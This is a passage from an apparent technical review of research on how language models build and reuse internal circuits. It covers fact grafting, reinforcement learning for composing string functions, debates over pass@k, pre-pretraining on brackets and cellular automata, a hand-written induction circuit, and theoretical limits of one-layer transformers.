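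$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{\mathcal{F}'} + \left(W_{\mathcal{F},\,\text{Impl}\,\mathcal{F}} - W_{\mathcal{F}}\right).$$

Each model's score was the average rank of the correct animal among 20, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about 9.5. The main graft improved the third model's score from 9.13 to 1.13, even though that model had never trained on the animals that matched its own facts. A control graft, taken from a model trained on the implications without the facts, improved the score only to 8.38. The main graft also made the original people's animals more likely, so it carried over some memorised answers as well as the route.

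The model also has to store a fact in the right layers. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues froze the first two thirds of the layers before teaching the model where people live. The model stored these facts in its last layers and recalled them perfectly, but the average rank of their implications was 6.50. The existing components for using such facts were in earlier layers, so they couldn't use facts stored so late. Layer order constrains the induction circuit in the same way.

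*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) makes a related distinction between active facts, which a model can use in further inferences, and inert facts, which it can only recall. It found that the best sign of an active fact was whether a linear formula could read it from the model before fine-tuning, which predicted new inferences better than recall did.

The ordering experiment tested one pattern of inference in one model, which was already trained on a large amount of text. Ordinary corpora usually mix facts with their implications, so the order that failed is probably uncommon for widely discussed facts. Order could matter more when a developer adds a batch of new documents late in training.

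### Composing known functions with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning allows a different test, because researchers can teach a model separate skills and then reward it only for combining them. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so the model doesn't need to see a worked solution.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions that change strings of letters. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another repeats a string a given number of times, so applying both to "tihess" with three repetitions gives "tihestihestihes". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model couldn't guess from their names what they did.

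In the first stage, the researchers showed the function definitions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and collected its correct solutions. They then removed the definitions and trained the model on those solutions, so it had to remember what each function did. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. The researchers trained it on one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

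| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Practice with pairs therefore helped the model with longer chains than it had practised, but only under reinforcement learning. A version trained on a mix of single functions and pairs did about as well on chains of three functions and reached about 15% on chains of four.

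Training on pairs also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On problems with three functions, the other models ignored part of the combination more than half the time. The model trained on pairs never did this, and most of its errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

The improvement partly transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basic skills of both tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on strings only. Its accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%. A model with the same practice on strings but no basic training in Countdown failed completely, so learning to combine steps helped only when the model already knew the steps.

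Other studies also found that practising skills separately is rarely enough. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills and found that, in almost all cases, models that had mastered both skills still failed when a solution required combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but practice on individual skills didn't reliably improve performance on the combined tasks.

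The effect also appears with less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined verifiable problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Models trained on chains of two did better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

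Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is 1%, a model will usually fail on a single attempt but has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Large values of $k$ therefore reveal abilities that a model has but rarely shows.

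Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

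Lucky guesses don't explain this result well. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the original models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely, while somewhat reducing their variety. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ones.

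Yuan and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their string problems. With one or two functions, the gap between the models shrank as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' results. With five functions, it grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such gains don't show up on standard benchmarks because the original models can already solve most of the problems.

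### What the original model must already have

Neither group could be sure what its models had been trained on before the experiments. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

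Reinforcement learning on problems of this length raised the models' accuracy when they had one attempt but not when they had 128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the original models often failed but occasionally succeeded. Training in this range raised the share of harder problems that the models solved within 128 attempts by up to 42%. It even helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the original models almost never solved. Training brought no such gains when the problems were too easy or too far beyond the models' abilities.

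Zhang and colleagues also varied the settings of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In the first stage of training, one setting had problems with up to 20 operations, while a rarer one had only two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the rare setting made up 0.1% or less of the first-stage data, the models couldn't apply their longer reasoning to it. At 1%, they could, even on problems with 20 operations. A few very simple examples were enough to connect the rare setting to methods the models had learned elsewhere.

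With the same total amount of computing, ordinary training on problems of 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning also beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

Training a model on separate skills can prepare it for reinforcement learning better than training it on complete solutions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models trained first on the two components of a task with models trained first on the whole task. After the same reinforcement learning, the models that started with the components did better at every amount of initial training data tested.

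### What would reconcile the findings

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes testing a model before reinforcement learning begins to measure whether it can carry out each step of a task when someone else has arranged the steps, and how often it produces a complete correct solution.

| Can it do each step? | Does it ever solve the whole problem? | What reinforcement learning should do |
|---|---|---|
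| Yes | Often enough | Make existing solutions more reliable |
| Yes | Rarely | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed |
| No | Rarely | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

The condition in the middle row matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues drew 16 attempts per problem and discarded any problem where all 16 failed. About 56% of problems produce at least one success if one attempt in 20 succeeds, but only about one problem in 6,000 does if the rate is one in 100,000. In experiments on three small language models, Qu found that models able to do every step reliably could still fail to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough to start large gains.

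This framework makes most of the results compatible. Yue and colleagues' models could already solve many of the benchmark problems, so training mainly made those solutions more frequent. Yuan and colleagues' model could sometimes combine two functions before reinforcement learning, and training made it do so reliably. By repeating this step, the trained model could solve longer problems that the original model almost never solved. Training therefore produced new complete solutions by strengthening a step the model could already sometimes perform.

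*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this reading with a model whose earlier training data the researchers knew completely. The model had learned to apply chains of simple symbol rewrites. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved, even when the original had far more attempts.

Some disagreement remains. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained three versions of a small language model to solve arithmetic problems, one working forwards from the start, one backwards from the end, and one either way at random. All three got about 80% right on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the version trained on both methods exceeded 95%, because it learned which method suited which problem. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only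 version at about 50%, and neither learned the method it lacked.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues count longer chains of reasoning as improvements to an existing method, while Yuan and colleagues count them as new skills. The dispute is partly about words, but there is also a real limit, since repeating a known step never led to a different way of solving the problem.

The decisive test would be to make both of Qu's measurements on a large model and an ordinary task, then predict the outcome of reinforcement learning before starting it. This is hard because there is no agreed list of the steps in, for example, a mathematical proof. A model might solve the whole problem but fail a test of a supposedly necessary step, which would suggest that the list was wrong.

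### Reuse inferred from answers and reuse observed inside

Most of the reinforcement-learning evidence comes from models' answers and written reasoning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, for example, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew Countdown solutions as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. Models succeeded on tree shapes they had not practised, and they learned balanced trees, such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, before deep and lopsided ones. Park and colleagues infer that the models reuse smaller calculations in larger ones. The inference is reasonable, but two calculations that look the same on the page could come from different components of the network.

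Written reasoning also makes circuits easier to reuse. A model that writes down the result of one function can read it back as input, so the circuit for the next function can start again from the first layer. Feng and colleagues' model had to combine facts without writing anything in between, so it couldn't use a fact stored in the last layers. If a model can compose written steps, that therefore doesn't show that it has joined two circuits internally.

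Observing reuse directly requires finding the components behind two abilities and intervening on them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* counted the heads that two tasks share in GPT-2 and also found through interventions that the two circuits follow largely the same process, which the count alone could not have shown.

Other overlaps are less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found three heads that all six circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B. One of them attended 7.9 times more to the marker at the start of the text than to the prompt, which heads often do when they contribute little. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task, so they are better candidates for reusable parts.

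A shared head can also do different jobs in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads whose output reflects the task a model is performing. When the same task was presented as an instruction and as a set of examples, 73% of these heads were common to both, and they produced the same outputs. Across different tasks, a shared head often produced different outputs. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes which facts a head responds to from how its output affects later components, and either can change between tasks. Strong evidence of reuse would show that both stay the same across tasks.

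Counting shared heads can also understate reuse. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied models' tendency to repeat words from their prompts. Searches based on different relations between words found different heads, but the effects of intervening on those heads repeatedly carried over to other relations, so the different sets of heads shared a mechanism.

Two tasks can also share circuitry because their tests use the same answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found partial reuse between two tasks that both required a yes-or-no answer, but notes that the tasks may share only the circuitry for giving that answer.

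Even if two circuits share components in a finished network, one didn't necessarily grow out of the other, because both could have formed at the same time. Showing that one grew out of the other requires a record of training as well as an intervention. Both are available for the induction circuit, since we know the order in which its features formed and the damage caused by removing the previous-token heads. A similar test for Yuan and colleagues' model would find the components that carry out single functions before reinforcement learning, disable them after it, and check whether the combinations of functions fail too.

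## Can artificial data or hand-written weights supply the same elements?

If networks build later circuits out of earlier ones, a developer could try to supply the earlier parts before ordinary training begins. One method is pre-pretraining, a short training stage, often on artificial data, that comes before pretraining on text. A more direct method is to write the parts into the starting weights by hand. Researchers have tried both methods and have compared them for the induction circuit.

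### Brackets before English

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) trained models first on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, and then on English web text.

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One bracket type | ((())) | Every opening bracket closes later |
| Nested brackets | ([{}]) | Several types, which may not cross |
| Crossing brackets | ([{])} | Several types, which may cross |
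| Copying | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

They expected the best language to have hierarchical dependencies, as grammar does, and a rule that a transformer can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. To judge whether a transformer could learn the rule, they asked whether a program in C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, could check it. If a C-RASP program can check a rule, some transformer can too.

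A C-RASP program can check brackets that are allowed to cross by using one counter per type, which goes up at an opening bracket and down at a closing one. For "([)]", the round-bracket counter runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square-bracket counter runs 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither drops below zero and both end at zero, so the string is valid. The same counters also accept "([])", so they don't distinguish crossing from nesting, and no C-RASP program can check whether brackets of several types are properly nested.

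The researchers trained a model with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of English. Crossing brackets helped most, and about 30 million tokens of them were enough. Using more made the final model worse. Nested brackets also helped, but the copying language didn't help at any length, and random strings hurt. Strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples but ignored the rule helped less than crossing brackets.

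These results fit the hypothesis, but a later one doesn't. Mita and colleagues (2026) designed a bracket language that has extra markers and lies outside C-RASP. Fittschen and colleagues note that it transferred better than crossing brackets did.

In a larger test, a model with a billion weights trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. A copy that trained on crossing brackets before English reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

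Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket stage, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English, and afterward switched off the other half of the heads. The model predicted English much better than it did with a random half switched off. The heads that mattered most for brackets were therefore still important for English, although the test doesn't identify what they compute.

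### Copying, sorting and removing duplicates

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on exercises generated by simple algorithms, such as repeating a sequence or removing duplicates from it. They then trained the same models on other tasks, including finding the value paired with a given marker in a long list.

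A model pretrained to repeat sequences got only 18.8% right on this retrieval task. When the researchers kept its attention layers but replaced everything else with fresh random weights, accuracy after training rose to 99.0%. The attention layers had learned something useful, but the MLPs' pretrained weights interfered with retrieval. For adding numbers with their digits reversed, the pretrained MLPs were more useful than the attention layers.

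This allowed the researchers to combine attention layers from a model trained to remove duplicates with MLPs from a model trained on a cellular automaton. The combined model averaged 89% over four tasks, while each source model had been weak on at least one of them. But its results on the two addition tasks varied widely between runs.

As a check, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys any circuit. This removed most of the benefit for retrieval but left some of the benefit for sorting and predicting text, so part of what looks like a learned skill can be a better range of starting values.

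*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) applied such exercises to larger models and ordinary datasets. Models first trained on a few million tokens of exercises needed 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics data to reach the same loss as models trained without the exercises. The main comparison used small models, but models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights also improved.

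Most of the benefit came from the pretrained attention layers when the later data was pure code, and from the pretrained MLPs when it was natural language. A model given only the pretrained MLPs needed 42% of the usual web text. Jiang and colleagues find the MLPs' benefit puzzling, because researchers often think of MLPs as storing facts, and the exercises contain none.

### Learning from cellular automata

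Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, use two-dimensional automata on a 12 by 12 grid. Each cell is in one of ten states, and a small neural network serves as the update rule. The researchers draw the network's weights at random for each sequence instead of training them, so each sequence has a new rule. They write the successive grids out as tokens and keep only sequences that a standard compression program can't shrink to less than half their size. To predict the next grid well, a model has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier grids.

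A model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 164 million automaton tokens and then on web text. Its final perplexity was 13.82, compared with 14.66 for a model trained only on web text and 14.36 for one trained on brackets first. Across models with 400 million to 3 billion weights, the improvement ranged from about 4% to 8.6%.

Most of the benefit again came from the attention layers, since replacing them with random weights after the first stage hurt performance more than replacing any other part. For web text, keeping the automaton-trained MLPs made the results worse, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found for language. The two groups used different exercises, so which layers are useful may depend on the exercise as well as the later data.

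Before training on any text, the automaton-trained models had 22 times as many prefix-matching heads as untrained models, which suggests that non-linguistic data can start an induction circuit. But untrained models have hardly any such heads, so even a small increase would produce a large ratio. The ratio also doesn't establish that these heads caused the later improvement.

The automata also beat a first stage of ordinary text, even when that stage was ten times as long. This comparison may have been unfair to text, because pre-pretraining usually restarts the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule between stages. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that restarting them between two stages of ordinary text made the final model worse.

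### Do the gains hold up?

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the bracket experiments in six European languages. It used nested and crossing brackets with 64 or 128 types, two tokenizers, and three runs of every combination. The results for the smallest models follow.

| Tokenizer | Better in all three runs | Mixed | Worse in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
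| Llama | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Gains were most reliable in English, where seven of the eight combinations helped in every run. One recipe, 128 types of nested bracket with the Llama tokenizer, helped in every run in all six languages. In many other cases, changing only the random seed turned a gain into a loss. Hu and colleagues' billion-weight result came from a single run.

The tokenizer may matter because the researchers wrote each bracket as a number, with 81 opening a pair and 209 closing it. The Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the model received "8", "1" and later "2", "0", "9", which makes the matching rule harder to detect.

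Stern and colleagues found a different weakness. They reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, using a model of 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of web text, and the automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the spread of the token embeddings' random starting values from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and adding the automata no longer made any difference. Lee and colleagues had compared automata with another specially designed random start, which did worse, but that doesn't rule out a simpler choice doing just as well.

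Even with a well-chosen start, artificial data made from brackets and automata helped models that trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. In these tests, models trained on the artificial data in addition to the text, which took extra computation. When Stern and colleagues gave every model the same total computation, using some of it on artificial data never lowered the final loss. This held even when a model had only 100 million tokens of text and trained on them many times, and also for a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens.

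The researchers suggest that models forget what they learned in the first stage. As soon as training switched to text, the models became worse at predicting brackets, automata or code. Keeping a little of this data in every batch prevented the forgetting, but didn't clearly improve predictions of ordinary text. But a model could stop giving brackets any probability and still keep the attention heads it used to match them, as Hu and colleagues' test of attention heads suggests.

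A larger study, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026), found more favourable results in models with up to 7 billion weights. Training first on crossing brackets improved the average score on ten benchmarks in most settings, usually by one or two percentage points. At 3 billion weights, the gain lasted through 100 billion tokens of training, and on one dataset the brackets reduced the training needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

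The brackets produced a stable gain on grammatical judgements in only one of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, but all 12 became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore argue that brackets teach retrieval over long distances. Their results with other exercises fit this explanation. Automata also require a model to look up a particular earlier position, and they helped about as much as brackets. Removing duplicates requires only a record of which tokens have appeared, and that exercise lowered the average by 7.2 points.

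Jiang and colleagues had found the same duplicate-removal exercise useful, but they used only a few million tokens of it, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used roughly a billion. The amount may explain the difference in results.

Stern's group mostly measured prediction loss, while Yamaguchi's mostly measured benchmark scores. Yamaguchi's group also used only one scheme for the random starting weights and ran most settings only once. Their results make a small lasting benefit plausible, but a better scheme might remove some of it.

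### A donor that keeps its circuits but loses its vocabulary

Fittschen and colleagues identified the circuit responsible for a very large gain, which none of the experiments above did. They trained each donor model on English, German, Turkish, crossing brackets, or English with every word replaced by its part of speech. They then used the donor's weights to start a second stage of training, which was always on English. All the models had the same 12-layer design with 127 million weights.

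Between the stages, the researchers discarded the tokenizer, the token embeddings and the output layer. They kept only the attention layers, the MLPs and the small scaling weights between them, so the second-stage model had to learn its vocabulary from scratch.

After 10 million words of the second stage, the best English donor had lowered perplexity by 45%. Turkish lowered it by 37%, German by 35%, parts of speech by 20% and brackets by 11%. Since German and Turkish donors did nearly as well as English ones, most of the benefit couldn't have come from knowledge of English.

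A very short first stage often did harm. A donor trained on one million words of English raised perplexity by 27% after 10 million words of the second stage, and the researchers don't know why.

The next table covers donors trained on 100 million words. Each row has its own tokenizer, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Words in second stage | No donor | English donor | Bracket donor |
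|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 250.4 | 137.5 | 242.6 |
| 30 million | 90.2 | 70.9 | 82.9 |
| 100 million | 46.6 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| 300 million | 33.2 | 32.9 | 32.2 |

The English donor's lead closely tracked when each model had induction heads. In a run of 100 million words, the lead peaked while only the model with a donor had them. It then shrank sharply between about 15 and 30 million words, as the model without a donor formed its own. The second stage also kept the donor's circuit in place. In three runs from the same English donor, the induction heads ended up in nearly the same positions, unlike in the runs from random weights.

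### Moving the circuit between models

To test whether the circuit caused the lead, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the English donor into a random model, a step they call grafting. In the reverse test, they replaced the same parts of the donor with fresh random weights. They then trained each model on 30 million words and measured how much of the donor's gain it achieved.

| Parts | Gain when copied into a random model | Gain left when replaced in the donor |
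|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |

The first layer and the six heads together recovered 79% of the gain, though they contain under 8% of the model's weights. Neither recovered more than 15% alone. The heads depend on the constant vector from the first layer's MLP. Tests that transfer only attention layers or only MLPs would split such a circuit and could miss it.

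The drop to 6% of the gain may not be due entirely to losing the circuit, because replacing the first layer alone removed 70% of the gain, and that layer probably has other useful functions. The comparison with random heads is more specific to the circuit. With the first layer replaced in both cases, replacing the circuit's heads left 6% of the gain, while replacing random heads left 28%.

### Programs compiled into transformers

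Copied weights could still contain some hidden information about language, so Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand. Compiled transformers are a precedent for this approach. A person writes a program, and software converts it into weights.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. "Select" compares positions, as attention does, and "aggregate" collects information from the selected ones. In RASP-like notation, the induction rule takes three lines:

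```
previous = aggregate(select(position, position - 1), token)
match    = select(previous, token)
answer   = aggregate(match, token)
```

The first line does the job of the previous-token head, and the other two do the matching and copying of the induction head.

RASP was originally a way of reasoning about transformers on paper. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and it turns comparisons into attention heads and calculations at a single position into MLPs. The researchers compiled programs that count tokens, sort them and check brackets. They wanted to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings they already knew.

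This approach hasn't produced a language model, mainly because somebody has to write the program first. Three lines are enough for exact copying, but nobody has written a program for everything that helps predict English. RASP is also better suited to tasks with one definite answer. If "b" has been followed once by "c" and once by "d", the last line would have to average the two symbols, whereas a language model can assign some probability to each. Because Tracr keeps every variable in a separate space, a compiled network also needs many more dimensions than a trained one, where many features can share the same directions.

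### Writing the induction circuit by hand

Fittschen and colleagues wrote only the induction circuit and left the rest of the model to training, so they did not need a complete program. They added the circuit to random weights, keeping the weights' overall scale normal, and placed each of its four parts where the donor had it.

Three heads in the first layer attend mostly to the current position and copy the token there. Their queries and keys use two similar random patterns, so a token matches itself better than it matches other tokens. The heads write the token's identity into a fixed set of 64 directions, where later heads can read it.

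**A constant vector.** The first layer's MLP has to write nearly the same vector at every position, whatever the token. Each of its 2,688 neurons multiplies two readings of its input $x$ and uses the product to scale an output direction:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n \mathrm{SiLU}(g_n\cdot x)\,(u_n\cdot x)\,d_n.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. Suppose the readings $g_n \cdot x$ and $u_n \cdot x$ are always equal, and are 2 for half the tokens and −2 for the others. The product of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)$ and $u_n \cdot x$ is then about 3.5 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, which average 2. If the readings have the same sizes but always opposite signs, the average is −2.

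In the donor, neurons with a positive average tended to write along one direction, and those with a negative average tended to write against it. A negative amount of the opposite direction is a push along the original one, so the two groups' contributions add up. The researchers gave the random neurons the same tendency, at the strength they had measured in the donor.

**Two previous-token heads.** These heads read the constant vector, so their queries and keys are the same at every position and carry no information about tokens. They find the previous position using rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with position. The attention score then depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between two tokens:

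$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{32} A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta - \varphi_p).$$

Here $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ rotates per token, and the weights set its strength $A_p$ and starting angle $\varphi_p$. For the eight fastest pairs, the researchers set $\varphi_p = \theta_p$, so each term becomes $A_p\cos(\theta_p(\Delta-1))$, which is largest one token back. The fastest pair alone would peak again about seven tokens back, after a full turn, but the pairs rotate at different speeds, so they don't all peak there.

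The slowest pairs barely rotate over short distances, so they can add almost the same negative amount at every distance. The researchers set this amount so that the total score is positive one token back, zero at two and negative beyond that. The finished heads put 97% and 99% of their attention on the previous token, about the same as the donor's heads.

In the **four induction heads**, the query reads the current token from the first set of directions, and the key reads the previous token from another set, where the previous-token heads have written it. The match uses only the slow pairs, so distance hardly affects it. The researchers made a matching token score about 12 on average. A match with that score would get $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, times as much weight as a position that scored zero. Before any training, these heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81.

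The heads then copy the token they find into a third set of directions. The new output layer is still random, so the model has to learn from text how to turn this information into a prediction.

After 30 million words, the model with the hand-built circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5. The full English donor reached 70.9, and models that started from ordinary random weights reached 88.4 (each figure is the median of three runs). The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs. The hand-built circuit contained no weights from the donor and no information about any particular language, so a model can gain an early lead of this size without either.

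Training had still supplied much of the design. The researchers took the positions of the heads, the pattern behind the constant vector and the roles of the fast and slow pairs from a donor trained on 100 million words of English. Someone working only from the textbook account of induction might well have left out the constant vector. The experiment therefore shows that people can rewrite an element by hand after data has produced it and they have analyzed it. Nobody has tested how well a circuit designed without those measurements would perform.

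### Why the head start fades

The natural-language advantage had almost disappeared by 300 million words. The model with the English donor then had a perplexity only 0.8% lower than the model with no donor, which is within the variation between runs. The model with no donor had long since learned its own induction circuit from ordinary text. 300 million words is a tiny amount of training data compared with the trillions of tokens used for current language models.

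Fittschen and colleagues tested the hand-built circuit only at 30 million words. Its benefit probably fades in the same way, because the model would soon learn the same thing from text. An element supplied in advance helps most when text is scarce, or when the model would learn it from text slowly or not at all.

This could also explain some of the conflict between earlier studies. A study that stops after 50 million tokens may find a large benefit, and one that continues to a billion may find none, even if both measure correctly. The best first-stage data can also change. At 10 million words the English donor was far ahead of the bracket donor, but at 300 million the bracket donor was ahead in all three runs, with perplexity 3% lower than with no donor.

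The induction circuit can't explain that result. The bracket donor had no induction heads, and the models that started from it formed them no earlier than models with no donor. The early lead from the bracket donor peaked after 4 to 5 million words, before any of the models in that comparison had an induction circuit. Training on brackets must have supplied something else that models learn more slowly from English text. Researchers have not yet identified it, so they can't write it into the weights by hand.

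## What does the learner have to supply?

A model without a hand-built induction circuit can learn one from ordinary text, but only if it has a suitable architecture and gradient descent can reach the circuit from its starting weights. Taken literally, the claim that data alone supplies a network's parts is false, because many mechanisms can fit any given dataset and something other than the data has to select one.

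### One dataset, many mechanisms

Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to every string of four bits, and the training data gives the answers for 12 of the 16 strings. The other four strings could have any answers, so $2^4 = 16$ different rules fit the data perfectly. For each unseen string, eight of these rules assign yes and eight assign no, so a learner that treats all 16 rules as equally likely has no basis for a guess.

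Giving the learner all 16 answers would leave only one rule that fits, but even complete data doesn't determine how a network computes that rule. For example, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, has four cases. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and it would give the same four answers either way.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on this function and enumerated the possible explanations of how it worked. Many subsets of its neurons reproduced the function perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also found that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour. So even a fully trained network may not contain a single circuit that counts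 as the mechanism.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The 16 rules are a small case of a general result. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of labelling examples yes or no (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). So a learner that beats chance on some labellings must do worse than chance on others. In a related theorem, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David showed that every learner has some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

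Goldblum and colleagues argue that these theorems don't justify designing a special learner for each problem, though people often cite them for that purpose. They reason that the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. At most about one random string in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. No learner can do well on data without a pattern, but text and photographs are highly compressible, so the average is a poor guide to how well a learner can do on them.

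A single bias towards simple patterns can also help in very different fields. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. Even language models with random weights assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences.

The theorems therefore show that a learner needs some bias, but not that the bias must be made for language. They also don't specify what "simple" means for a transformer. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) calls the simplicity bias a "broad and vague" description, and results about particular architectures are more informative.

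### Why the second layer matters

One-layer models trained on ordinary text never formed induction heads, although two-layer models did. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a minimum size for any one-layer transformer that always finds the token after the latest earlier match. If the text has $n$ tokens, then

$$h \cdot m \cdot p \ge c\,n,$$

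where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the length of the list of numbers at each position, $p$ is the number of bits of precision and $c$ is a constant. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed $h$ and $m$, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$. Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the one-layer minimum by 1,000 but only doubles the logarithm.

In the proof, two imagined people, Alice and Bob, each know part of a text such as "0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?". Alice knows the bold tokens, and Bob knows the others. The only earlier "?" is followed by "0", so the right answer for the final "?" is "0". Bob knows where the earlier "?" is but not which token follows it. If Alice has to send one message without knowing which of her tokens Bob needs, she must send all of them, which takes $k$ bits for $k$ tokens.

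A one-layer transformer would let Alice send less. Each position's key and value depend only on its own token and place in the text, so she can calculate the combined contribution of her tokens without knowing where Bob's "?" is. For each head she sends a weighted average and a total weight, which take roughly $m \cdot p$ bits. Bob adds the contribution of his own tokens and computes the answer. The message must still carry $k$ bits, so $h \cdot m \cdot p$ has to grow in proportion to $k$. With two layers Alice can't do this, because the first layer can mark each of her positions according to whether "?" came just before it.

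The theorem gives a rate of growth but not the size at which real models fail. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 numbers per position and 16-bit precision, the product of these three numbers is about 147,000, well above the 1,024-token context of a typical small model. In principle, a large enough one-layer model could collect the whole text at the last position and search it with its MLP, but training doesn't seem to find such solutions easily. Sanford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on an induction task but two-layer ones learned it.

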